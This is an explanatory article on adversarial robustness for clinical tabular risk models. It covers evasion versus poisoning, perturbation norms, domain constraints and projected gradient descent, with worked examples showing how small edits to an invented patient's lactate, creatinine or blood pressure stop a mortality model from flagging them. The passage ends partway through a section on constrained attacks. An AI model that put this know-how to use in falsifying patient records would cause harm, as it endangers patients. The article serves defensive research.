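# Adversarial training with bounded perturbations on clinical tabular data: what it protects against and what it costs

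## Clinical risk models and adversarial examples

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do less damage to its predictions. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, and some have since applied it to tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as banks' loan applications and hospitals' laboratory results. There is little direct clinical evidence, and the most detailed results found so far come from one intensive-care dataset, released for the 2020 Women in Data Science (WiDS) datathon.

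### A patient as a row of numbers

In a clinical table, each row is a patient and each column is a feature, such as serum potassium, heart rate, age, or a yes-or-no entry for a diagnosis. One more column holds the outcome that the model has to predict. According to *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the WiDS table covers 91,713 patients, 8.6% of whom died, and has 186 features for each patient.

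| Patient | Age | Potassium (mmol/L) | Heart rate (beats/min) | Diabetes | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 5.2 | 110 | yes | yes |
| B | 54 | 4.1 | 78 | no | no |
| C | 66 | 3.8 | 92 | yes | no |

A risk model uses everything in a patient's row except the last column to estimate the probability that the patient will die. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters so that its estimates match the outcomes in past records as closely as possible. The hospital then picks a threshold to turn the estimated risk into a decision. If the threshold is 0.5, the model flags a patient at 0.51 but not one at 0.49, so a change to the row that barely moves the risk can still reverse the decision.

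The columns come in different units, and developers usually standardise them before fitting by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average patient in every column. This helps many models to train, and in adversarial training it also gives a common scale for the size of a change. If, for illustration, potassium has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L and heart rate one of 20 beats per minute, a limit of 6 units on the raw values would allow a minor heart-rate change of 6 beats per minute. It would also allow a potassium change of 6 mmol/L, which would take patient A either to a life-threatening 11.2 mmol/L or to an impossible negative concentration. In standard deviations, the heart-rate change is 0.3 and the potassium change is 12. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular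 Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) builds the same division into one of its measures, so that a given change counts for more in a feature that varies little from record to record.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the prediction is wrong, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack instead alters the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a hospital, an evasion attacker would change patient A's potassium value before it reaches the model, which would harm only patient A's prediction. A poisoning attacker would change the old records used to train the model, which could spoil predictions for future patients.

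Published work on "adversarial attacks" in medicine often concerns attacks on training data. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) subjected models of Parkinson's disease to data poisoning and label leakage, and the accuracy of its random forest (a model that pools many decision trees) fell by 20%. That result does not show how the same model, once trained, would handle an altered record. Adversarial training with bounded changes defends against such alterations, which are known as evasion attacks. For tabular data, NIST uses healthcare as an example for poisoning and privacy attacks, and finance as an example for evasion.

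Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its structure and fitted parameters, and can compute exactly how the error responds to each feature. A black-box attacker can at most submit records and see the model's outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. An attacker without access to the model can still use white-box methods by building a substitute model, attacking that, and trying the result on the real one. NIST lists this among the standard black-box methods.

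### Measuring the size of a change

A bounded attack needs a budget, ε, which is the largest alteration allowed. The size of an alteration can be measured in several ways. Suppose someone changes patient A's potassium from 5.2 to 5.0 and heart rate from 110 to 104. On the standardised scale, the changes are −0.4 and −0.3.

The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, here 0.4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. The L0 norm is the number of features changed, here 2.

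These choices allow very different attacks, even with the same budget. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can move all 186 features of a WiDS record by half a standard deviation each, for a total L2 distance of about 6.8. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over those features can move each by less than 0.04 standard deviations. An L0 budget of 1 lets the attacker change only one feature, but by any amount. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and feature scale.

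### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Write x for a patient's record, y for the true outcome and θ for the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a model that put 57% on the death of a patient who died has a loss of 0.56, and one that put 45% on it has a loss of 0.80. Write S(x) for the perturbation set, all the altered versions of the record that the attacker may produce, given which values can change and by how much. The attacker's problem is then

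$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

A bounded attack on tabular data searches all permitted versions of a record for the one on which the model does worst. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack this way, using a norm and a budget to set which versions are permitted. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also requires the altered record to satisfy domain constraints, which are rules that every valid record obeys, such as a day's minimum value not exceeding its maximum.

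Consider an invented example. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. This one gives potassium a weight of 0.8 and heart rate a weight of 0.5 per standard deviation. Patient A, who died, has a sum of 0.3 and so a risk of 57%. The attacker may shift each of the two features by up to 0.4 standard deviations. The worst permitted change lowers both by the full amount, to a potassium of 5.0 and a heart rate of 102. The sum drops by 0.32 + 0.20 to −0.22 and the risk drops to 45%, so at a threshold of 50% the model no longer flags the patient.

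The defender chooses θ knowing that the attacker will respond:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss when every record is replaced by its worst permitted version. D is the population of patients, though in practice the average is taken over the training records. Standard training minimises the same average over the unaltered records. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this min-max objective the field's common framework. They treat the inner maximisation as the attack and the outer minimisation as robust training, and trace the form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

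The objective is appealing because a small enough worst-case loss on a record guarantees that no permitted alteration of that record fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee does not cover alterations outside S(x). Solving the inner problem exactly is also usually infeasible for a neural network, so training relies on an approximate attack that increases the loss step by step.

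NIST dates the first adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups with independently finding an effective gradient-based attack method in 2013. The groups were Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* showed that a change a person could hardly see made image networks fail, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Logistic regression, the model behind many clinical risk scores, can also be fooled. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.25.

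### Measuring performance when few patients die

If 90 of 1,000 intensive-care patients die, which is close to the WiDS rate, a model that flags nobody is 91% accurate but has no clinical use.

Compare a real one. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues report the clean performance (performance on unaltered records) of a TabTransformer, a neural network designed for tables, after standard training on WiDS. Its accuracy is 81.0%, ten points below that of flagging nobody. Applied to the thousand patients, its published rates give roughly these counts:

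| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 169 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 741 |

Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 68 of 90, or 75.5%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 68 of 237, or 28.7%. Which matters more depends on what clinicians do in response to a flag. *How could artificial intelligence aid clinicians caring for preterm neonates* gives the example of a sepsis model. If a flag only brings a clinician to the cot, a missed infection is arguably worse than a false alarm, but that balance changes if the flag leads to an invasive procedure.

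The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) condenses all four counts into one number. With TP and FP for the correctly and wrongly flagged, and TN and FN for the correctly and wrongly unflagged,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The MCC runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0. The counts above give 0.38. A model that flags nobody makes the fraction 0/0, which analysts set to 0 by convention, so that model scores no better than guessing even if its accuracy is high.

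The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. For the TabTransformer it is 0.874. Clinical papers disagree about how far to trust the AUC when outcomes are rare. *Machine learning for predicting emergency department visits* calls it particularly valuable on unbalanced data, while *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* warns that it can conceal poor sensitivity for outcomes such as death. Both are partly right, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. A low death rate therefore doesn't inflate it the way it inflates accuracy, but the AUC also can't show how many alarms are false. If half of the thousand patients had died, the same model with the same recall and the same false-alarm rate among survivors would have a precision of about 80%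 instead of 29%, with no change in AUC.

The AUC also doesn't show where the decision threshold falls. On a credit-scoring dataset in *Tabular Bench*, one adversarially trained network had an AUC of 0.656 but flagged no one. Its accuracy was 79.9%, and its recall and MCC were both 0.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked records that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The benchmark attacks only the critical class, which in WiDS is the patients who died. It does not attack patients the model already misses, but counts them as errors. In the example, it therefore attacks 68 of the 90 patients who died. If the attack pushes 20 of them below the threshold, 48 of the 90 remain flagged and robust accuracy is 53%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed recall. It also excludes survivors, so a model that flagged every patient would score 100%. The result depends on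 the attack, since a weak one that misses harmful alterations overstates the model's robustness.

### Whether a small change keeps its meaning

Both problems hold the outcome y fixed while the record changes. This is easy to defend for images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the familiar example of an altered picture of a panda that looks identical to the original. The picture still shows a panda, so a network that names another animal is wrong. Mądry and colleagues accordingly choose the perturbation set for images to capture what looks alike to a person. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues state the underlying assumption that people would put the slightly altered image in the same class as before.

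A reader who sees only an altered table cannot detect the change by eye. He and colleagues (2024) compare an altered photograph of a koala, in which the change is invisible, with an altered diabetes record, in which a reader can pick out the changed numbers. Their comparison assumes that the reader also has the original record. A clinician who sees only a potassium of 5.0 has no reason to suspect that it was changed from 5.2.

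The same change in a recorded value can be a data-entry error or a real difference in health. If patient A's potassium was really 5.2 mmol/L and someone typed 5.0, the patient and the outcome are unchanged, so a lower predicted risk is an error. If it was really 5.0, the record describes a slightly different state of health, and a lower risk may be correct. The model receives the same number in both cases. Whether a difference of 0.2 mmol/L is too small to matter depends on how potassium affects health and on the patient, and can't be determined from a norm.

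## The perturbation set: which clinical values may change, and by how much

A norm and a budget limit the total size of a change, which is usually enough for a photograph. In a clinical table, a change within that limit could still make a patient two years younger, or put the day's lowest blood pressure above the highest. Researchers who attack tabular models therefore add rules about individual features, so that the perturbation set contains only records that are close to the original and obey every rule.

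### Four kinds of rule

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues use four types of domain constraint: immutability, boundaries, feature types and relations between features. Written out in full, the set for a record x is

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon;\;\; x'_i=x_i \text{ for } i\in I;\;\; l_i\le x'_i\le u_i;\;\; x'_i\in T_i;\;\; g_j(x')\le b_j\}.$$

Here I is the list of immutable features, l and u are the lowest and highest accepted values of each feature, and T is each feature's type, such as integer. Each g is a relation between features. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) expresses all its constraints in the form of g, as a list of inequalities.

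An **immutable** feature keeps its original value in every permitted version of the record. Age and sex are the obvious clinical examples, but which features are immutable depends more on the assumed attacker than on biology. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) treats 19 features of a lending dataset as immutable because the lender controls them and a borrower can't change them. In a hospital, a clerk might mistype a date of birth but have no access to a potassium result that the analyser sends straight to the record, so a perturbation set for that clerk's errors would let age vary but keep potassium fixed.

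Each feature has a lowest and a highest accepted value, which in the lending data are the minimum and maximum in the training set. The same method would give very loose limits in intensive care, where recorded lactates range from normal to the levels seen in severe shock. A single typing error in the training data would loosen the limits further.

A heart rate is recorded as a whole number, a diabetes entry as yes or no, and an admission source as one item from a list. An attack that treats these values as continuous can produce a diabetes value of 0.3, which no real record contains.

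Some clinical values constrain others. The day's minimum cannot exceed its maximum, the highest heart rate of the first hour cannot exceed that of the first day, and mean arterial pressure lies between the diastolic and systolic pressures. Even a small perturbation can break these rules. If a patient's systolic pressure ranged from 108 to 112 mmHg over the day, raising the minimum by 5 and lowering the maximum by 5 gives a minimum of 113 and a maximum of 107.

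Features that software computes from other features must change with them. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so a change in weight requires a matching change in the index. Severity scores are harder to handle because they move in steps. Suppose a score adds a point when creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is above 2.0 mg/dL. Lowering creatinine from 2.1 to 1.9 removes the whole point. If the standard deviation is 1.2 mg/dL for creatinine and 3 points for the score, creatinine changes by 0.17 standard deviations and the score by 0.33. An L-infinity budget of 0.25 would allow the creatinine change alone, but a record with both changes would fall outside the set. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues describe the same arrangement in credit scoring, where the applicant can alter some features and the lender's internal processing produces others.

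The 2021 framework introduced a small formal language that covers all four types. It allows comparisons, arithmetic, lists of accepted values, "and" and "or", and references to a feature's original value. Immutability is then the rule that the new value equals the original one. The language can also express one-way rules by comparing the new value with the original. In a dataset of network traffic, Simonetto and colleagues assume that an attacker can't reduce the number of connections. A clinical equivalent would be a running total of drug doses, which can only grow. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and *Tabular Bench* both list 30 relations for the WiDS intensive-care data, although the main text of *Tabular Bench* gives 31. All of them are linear, so none can encode a formula like the one for body mass index.

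Leaving out the rules can distort the results considerably. On the lending data, a standard gradient attack fooled a neural network on 22% of the loans, but none of the altered records was valid. But the rules restrain an attacker only if something enforces them. Simonetto and colleagues assume a monitoring system quarantines any record that breaks a rule. If a hospital's software accepts a minimum above the maximum, its attackers have a larger perturbation set than the benchmark allows.

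### An invented patient

The remaining calculations use an invented patient, D, and a logistic regression with four features. The model's intercept, the constant it adds to every patient's sum, is −2.0.

| Feature | Recorded value | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution to score | Largest change at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 78 years | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | none (immutable) |
| Lactate | 5.0 mmol/L | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.5 mmol/L |
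| Creatinine | 2.5 mg/dL | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.3 mg/dL |
| Systolic pressure | 110 mmHg | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 5 mmHg |

The contributions add up to 2.28. Subtracting 2.0 leaves a score of 0.28, which corresponds to a 57% risk of death. At a threshold of 50%, the model flags the patient.

The last column converts the budget into clinical units by multiplying it by each feature's standard deviation. The assumed standard deviations are 2.0 mmol/L for lactate, 1.2 mg/dL for creatinine and 20 mmHg for systolic pressure. This lets clinicians judge a budget of 0.25, which would otherwise mean little to them, as a change of 0.5 mmol/L in lactate or 5 mmHg in systolic pressure.

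Under an L-infinity budget of 0.25, the attacker can make all the changes in the last column at once. Lowering lactate and creatinine and raising the blood pressure reduces the score by 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.45. This brings the score to −0.17 and the risk to 46%, so the model no longer flags the patient. If the attacker could also change age, the score would fall to −0.32 and the risk to 42%.

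An L2 budget of the same size is stricter, because the three changes share it. The largest possible reduction is 0.25 × √(0.9² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.276, which leaves a score of 0.004 and a risk of 50.1%, so the patient narrowly stays flagged. Instead of choosing a budget, some researchers look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* defines its attack as the smallest L2 change that satisfies the constraints and causes an error. For patient D that distance is 0.28/1.105, or about 0.253.

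Missing values fit badly into this scheme. Developers often fill a gap with the column's average, which is 0 on the standardised scale. If someone deletes patient D's lactate and the software fills in the average, the score falls by 1.08 and the risk drops to 31%. Deleting this one result lowers the score far more than the worst permitted change to all three, but a budget of 0.25 or 0.5 doesn't allow it because the lactate has moved by 1.2 standard deviations. Some tables also have a column that records whether a test was done. In those tables, either the test was done or the value must equal the fill-in value, a rule that the 2021 language can express with its "or". A set that includes deletions would have to add them as a separate kind of change, because enlarging the ball to reach them would also admit every other lactate within 1.2 standard deviations.

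### Laboratory error and day-to-day variation

One way to choose a budget is to start from the errors that laboratories already tolerate. In the United States, rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) require each result a laboratory reports on assessment samples to fall within a stated distance of a target value known to the assessors. The current limits have been in force since 2025. If an attack stays within such limits, the altered result could have come from an acceptable laboratory testing the same blood. It is reasonable to keep the outcome fixed because the patient's prospects would be the same.

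Limits of this kind are often percentages, whereas a standardised budget is a fixed amount, so the two are hard to compare directly. Suppose the limit for creatinine is 10%. At patient D's level of 2.5 mg/dL, it allows an error of 0.25, close to the budget of 0.3. At a healthy level of 0.8, it allows only 0.08, and the budget is almost four times that. At a level of 6.0, in someone with kidney failure, it allows 0.6, twice the budget. A developer can avoid this mismatch by fitting the model on the logarithm of creatinine, because a fixed change in the logarithm is a fixed percentage change in the original value.

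Within-person biological variation is another guide to setting the budget. Two samples taken from a stable person on different days will differ a little even if the laboratory makes no error. Blood pressure varies more quickly, and two readings a few minutes apart can differ by 5 mmHg. These are real changes in the body, but they are of little use in predicting whether the patient will survive. We can therefore also reasonably assume that a perturbation smaller than the usual within-person variation leaves the outcome unchanged. Both guides give different limits for different tests, so there is no reason to expect the same fraction of a standard deviation to suit lactate, creatinine and blood pressure.

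### What a budget of 0.5 means in the WiDS data

The main benchmark uses the same budget for every dataset rather than deriving one from clinical limits. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues set an L2 budget of 0.5 for phishing addresses, loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients. They chose the L2 norm as the most established measure. In *Tabular Bench*, they acknowledge that nobody has tested the competing measures of imperceptibility against human judgement, and that there is no clear reason to prefer one of them.

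Converting 0.5 into clinical units requires the scale of the features. The two papers' descriptions of WiDS give neither this scale nor a list of the mutable features. According to *Datasets*, the documentation of the benchmark's software by SERVAL, the Luxembourg group that maintains it, every dataset comes with a file that marks which columns the attacker can modify. The file also gives each column's type, minimum and maximum.

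Both papers state that their dataset design follows the protocol of the 2021 framework, which assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1, so WiDS may be scaled the same way. If so, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half its observed range. The table compares this reading with one in which the features are standardised. It uses the standard deviations assumed for patient D and invented ranges of 20 mmol/L for lactate, 12 mg/dL for creatinine and 200 mmHg for systolic pressure.

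| How the attacker spends an L2 budget of 0.5 | Lactate (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised features, all on one value | 1.0 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Standardised features, evenly over 186 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Features from 0 to 1, all on one value | 10 | 6 | 100 |
| Features from 0 to 1, evenly over 186 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 7 |

On standardised features, the budget allows either one moderate change or many tiny ones. On features scaled from 0 to 1, it allows a 100 mmHg change in systolic pressure, which is too large to mistake for measurement error. It also allows a 6-point change on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness in whole points from 3 to 15. That is half the scale's range, enough to make a fully alert patient appear to have a severely reduced level of consciousness. The even split understates how much the attacker can change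 each value, because it assumes that all 186 features are mutable.

Yes-or-no features have the opposite problem. Simonetto and colleagues justify the L2 norm partly by saying that it suits both numerical and categorical features. But if diabetes is coded as 0 or 1, changing it is a move of 1.0, twice the budget of 0.5. Standardising makes the move larger, because a column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a switch covers at least 2 standard deviations. On either scale, the budget makes every yes-or-no feature immutable in practice, even if the file marks it as mutable.

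In the earlier framework, Simonetto and colleagues chose the budgets by testing how well the attacks worked. For the lending data, they tried several values and settled on 0.2, because their search-based attack hardly improved beyond that point and they wanted a high success rate to measure defences against. For the network traffic, they used 4. During training, they gave the defender a quarter of the attacker's budget, which was 0.05 for lending and 1.0 for network traffic. This is a sensible way to set up a defence experiment, but it doesn't establish that a loan officer or a clinician would consider a change of 0.2 small.

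### Sets with a different shape

A uniform ball gives every feature the same budget once they share a scale. The simplest alternative is a separate budget for each feature, in its own units. Suppose clinicians accept an error of 0.2 mmol/L in lactate, 0.25 mg/dL in creatinine and 10 mmHg in systolic pressure. The worst combination of errors within these limits lowers patient D's score by 0.39 and the risk to 47%, so the model again stops flagging the patient. About half of the reduction in score now comes from blood pressure, whereas half came from lactate under a uniform budget of 0.25. A defender who trained against the uniform ball would therefore have prepared mainly for changes in lactate rather than blood pressure.

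Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give a general method for building such sets. Write δ for the change to the record. Instead of requiring ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, they require

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where Ω is a matrix that stretches the change before the norm measures it. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, each entry is the weight of one feature, and doubling the weight halves the room that the feature has. The same construction can block changes to immutable features altogether.

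Other choices of Ω take account of correlations. Systolic and mean arterial pressure tend to rise and fall together, so a record in which one goes up and the other goes down is suspicious even if both changes are small. The Mahalanobis distance captures this by measuring a change against the correlations in the data:

$$d(\delta)=\sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Assume that the two pressures have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 0.25 standard deviations gives a distance of 0.26, and raising one while lowering the other gives 0.79. The ordinary L2 distance is 0.35 in both cases. Erdemir and colleagues prove a link between this distance and how probable the altered record is, but only for data that follow a Gaussian distribution. Many laboratory values don't, lactate among them, because most patients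 have low values and a few have very high ones.

Their experiments covered malware, credit risk and spam, but no clinical data. They trained networks against uniform and non-uniform sets, matched so that the average L2 size of the changes was about the same, and then tested them on attacks from other work. The non-uniform sets protected better in all three applications. In the Windows malware test, they took as their best case a set that allowed changes only to the feature groups that the real attacks affect. A correlation-based set built from harmless files came closest to it at all but one budget. This suggests that knowing which values an attacker can change helps considerably, and that the correlations can partly replace that knowledge.

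Researchers agree less on how to weight features by importance. Erdemir and colleagues allow larger changes to features that correlate strongly with the outcome, since changing those affects the prediction most. LowProFool, an attack that He and colleagues describe in *TabAttackBench*, instead penalises changes to those features, on the assumption that an expert would be watching them and would overlook changes elsewhere. For patient D, lactate would have the largest budget under the first scheme and one of the smallest under the second. The first scheme is suited to protecting the prediction where it is most exposed, and the second to hiding an attack from a human reader.

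Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject similarity as the main limit. They ask whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, and conclude that the question has no good answer for tables. Nor does it matter much to a fraudster, who would happily make a conspicuous change if it worked. Their set contains every feasible record that the attacker can afford:

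$$S(x)=\{x' \text{ feasible} : c(x,x')\le\varepsilon\},$$

where c is the cost of turning one record into the other, in money or effort. The cost can differ by direction, so that adding a false entry may be cheap while deleting a genuine one is expensive.

In a hospital, changing a blood pressure that a nurse types in by hand might take 1 unit of effort, and changing a result inside the laboratory's own system might take 20. An attacker with a budget of 5 units can't change patient D's lactate or creatinine but can enter any plausible blood pressure. Raising it from 110 to 125 mmHg brings the predicted risk just below 50%. A uniform budget of 0.25 excludes this 15 mmHg change because it permits only 5 mmHg, yet it includes laboratory changes that this attacker can't make.

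Kireev and colleagues also let the budget depend on what the attacker stands to gain. If a successful attack on record x is worth g(x) and the attacker insists on a profit of at least τ, the most they will spend is g(x) − τ. Records worth more to the attacker therefore need protection against larger changes. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher ones. Estimating even a lower bound is difficult for clinical data, because it requires some idea of who would alter a value and why, and a falsified lactate result has no obvious market price.

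### Whether the outcome survives the change

Training with any of these sets still keeps the recorded outcome fixed when the clinical values change. That is right if the change represents a recording error, such as patient A's mistyped potassium, but may be wrong if it represents a real difference in health, and the model can't distinguish the two.

Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that a changed record keep its true class. They argue that an attack is a valid threat if it is feasible, affordable and achieves the attacker's goal. This works well for fraud, because changing the size of a purchase doesn't change whether the card was stolen. Death in intensive care is different, because it depends on the same physiology that the features measure.

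The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the outcome stays the same. Falsifying a record doesn't change the outcome, however large the falsification, because typing a lactate of 1.0 for patient D doesn't make the patient any healthier. A real difference in lactate changes the risk somewhat, even if the difference is small. The argument for a small ball is that small real differences usually change the risk only a little, so treating them as errors does little harm.

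How much is lost depends on the features and the budget. Suppose the logistic regression describes the true risks. Of 1,000 patients like D, about 570 will die. Of 1,000 patients of the same age whose lactate really is 4.5, creatinine 2.2 and systolic pressure 115, about 458 will die. The second group lies inside D's perturbation set at an L-infinity budget of 0.25. A model that gave everyone in both groups the same risk would have to predict about 51%, and would miss a real difference of 112 deaths per thousand. If only creatinine differed, by the same 0.3 mg/dL, the true risks would be 57% and 54%, and the model would miss a much smaller difference.

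Adversarial training weakens the link a model learns between lactate and death because the attack shifts each patient's lactate toward values the model associates with the opposite outcome. Suppose one patient died with a lactate of 4.8 mmol/L, another survived with 4.4, and the attack can change lactate by up to 0.5. If the model links high lactate to death, the attack causes the largest error by lowering the first value to 4.3 and raising the second to 4.9. The model then trains on data in which the patient who died had the lower lactate, even though both original values were correct. The attack can reverse the order of any such pair less than 1.0 mmol/L apart.

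With a large budget, the perturbation set includes clearly different patients. Simonetto and colleagues point out that an attack will always succeed if the budget is large enough, because even a genuine record from the other class then counts as an adversarial example. If the WiDS features are scaled from 0 to 1 and lactate is mutable, the set around a patient who died with a lactate of 9 mmol/L contains an otherwise identical record with a normal lactate of 1 mmol/L. A model that gave both records the same risk, and did so for every patient, would no longer be using lactate.

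## Projected gradient descent when only some features can change

A perturbation set usually holds far too many records to try one by one. For patient D and a logistic regression, a short calculation finds the worst one, because each feature moves the score in a fixed direction. In a neural network, the effect of lactate can depend on creatinine, blood pressure and the lactate value itself, so the attacker has to search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches in small steps, and on clinical tables each step needs corrections that an attack on photographs can mostly leave out.

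### The steps of the attack

PGD starts from the original record, or from a random point near it, and repeats the following cycle.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells how fast the loss rises as each feature increases.
2. Set the gradient to zero on the immutable features.
3. Move the record a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change is now over the budget, project the record onto the ball, which means moving it to the nearest point within the budget.
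5. Clip each feature to its lowest and highest accepted values, and round the features that must be whole numbers.
6. Recompute the features that software derives from others, such as body mass index.
7. Check that the record obeys every rule, lies within the budget and receives the wrong prediction.

Under an L-infinity budget, the cycle is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\; m\odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

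Here k counts the steps and η is the step size. The mask m contains a 1 for each mutable feature and a 0 for each immutable one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every mutable feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η. Π stands for the corrections in steps 4 to 6.

Patient D died, and the model had predicted a 43% probability of survival. For a logistic regression, the loss gradient for each feature is then −0.43 times its weight: −0.26 for age, −0.39 for lactate, −0.22 for creatinine and +0.17 for systolic pressure. The mask keeps age fixed. With a budget of 0.25 and a step of 0.1, the attack proceeds as follows.

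| Step | Lactate (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 2.50 | 110 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.38 | 112 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.26 | 114 | −0.08 | 48% |
| 3, before projection | 4.4 | 2.14 | 116 | −0.26 | 44% |
| 3, after projection | 4.5 | 2.20 | 115 | −0.17 | 46% |

The model stops flagging the patient at step 2. Step 3 exceeds the budget, so the projection brings each value back to 0.25 standard deviations from where it started, and further steps would change nothing.

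Under an L2 budget of 0.25, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a length of 0.1, so lactate moves most. Three steps lower the score from 0.28 to 0.17, then 0.06, then −0.05. Without projection, the negative score would count as a successful attack, but the record has moved 0.3 in total, which exceeds the budget. Projection shortens the move to 0.25 and raises the score to the same 0.004 as before, so the patient stays flagged.

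The attack has to apply the mask before it takes the step. If the attacker runs the L2 attack on all four features and restores the patient's true age only at the end, the attack uses part of the budget on age, and the score stops at 0.037. Under an L-infinity budget the order makes no difference for this patient, because each feature has its own limit.

Derived features also affect the gradient. Suppose a model gives body weight a coefficient of −0.3 and body mass index one of +0.5, both on standardised scales, and that raising weight by one standard deviation raises the index by 0.9 standard deviations at the patient's height. An attack that treats the two features as separate would raise the weight to lower the predicted risk. Raising it by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.03, but recomputing the index adds 0.045, so the risk goes up. The attack should instead use the combined effect of a change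 in weight, which is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = +0.15, and lower the weight.

### Why correcting one rule can break another

Clipping a feature to its bounds keeps a record inside the perturbation ball, because the original value was within those bounds and clipping can only move the feature closer to it. Constraints that relate features to each other are harder to combine with the ball's limit.

Suppose a patient's lowest, average and highest systolic pressures were 108, 110 and 112 mmHg, and a step of the attack has changed them to 113, 110 and 110. The lowest now exceeds the average. The nearest values that correct this are 111.5 for both, but that puts the average above the highest, which is still 110. Setting the average and the highest to 110.75 fixes that but leaves the lowest, at 111.5, above the average again. The record is still invalid, even though each correction moved the values to the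 nearest point that satisfied its own rule.

Repeating the corrections brings all three pressures closer and closer to 111. With linear rules like these, repeated rounds always approach a valid record, because at least one exists (the original). They may not when a rule works in steps. For example, the earlier severity score loses a point (0.33 standard deviations) when creatinine drops from 2.1 to 1.9. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.25, projection restores a quarter of the point, and recomputing the score removes it again. The two corrections can alternate forever, because neither changes creatinine, which would have to go back above 2.0 for the record to be valid.

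Rounding can also push a record slightly outside the ball. If the budget allows a heart rate to rise by 4.5 beats per minute, rounding the result up to a whole number can exceed that limit. Rounding toward the original value avoids this. The final check is still necessary because a correction can satisfy its own constraint and violate another.

### CPGD and CAPGD

Constrained PGD (CPGD), which comes from the 2021 framework of Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, handles the rules inside the loss. The attack maximises

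$$L'(x')=L(\theta,x',y)-\sum_j \mathrm{penalty}_j(x'),$$

where each penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the distance from obeying it. For the rule that a day's minimum cannot exceed its maximum, the penalty can be the excess of the minimum over the maximum.

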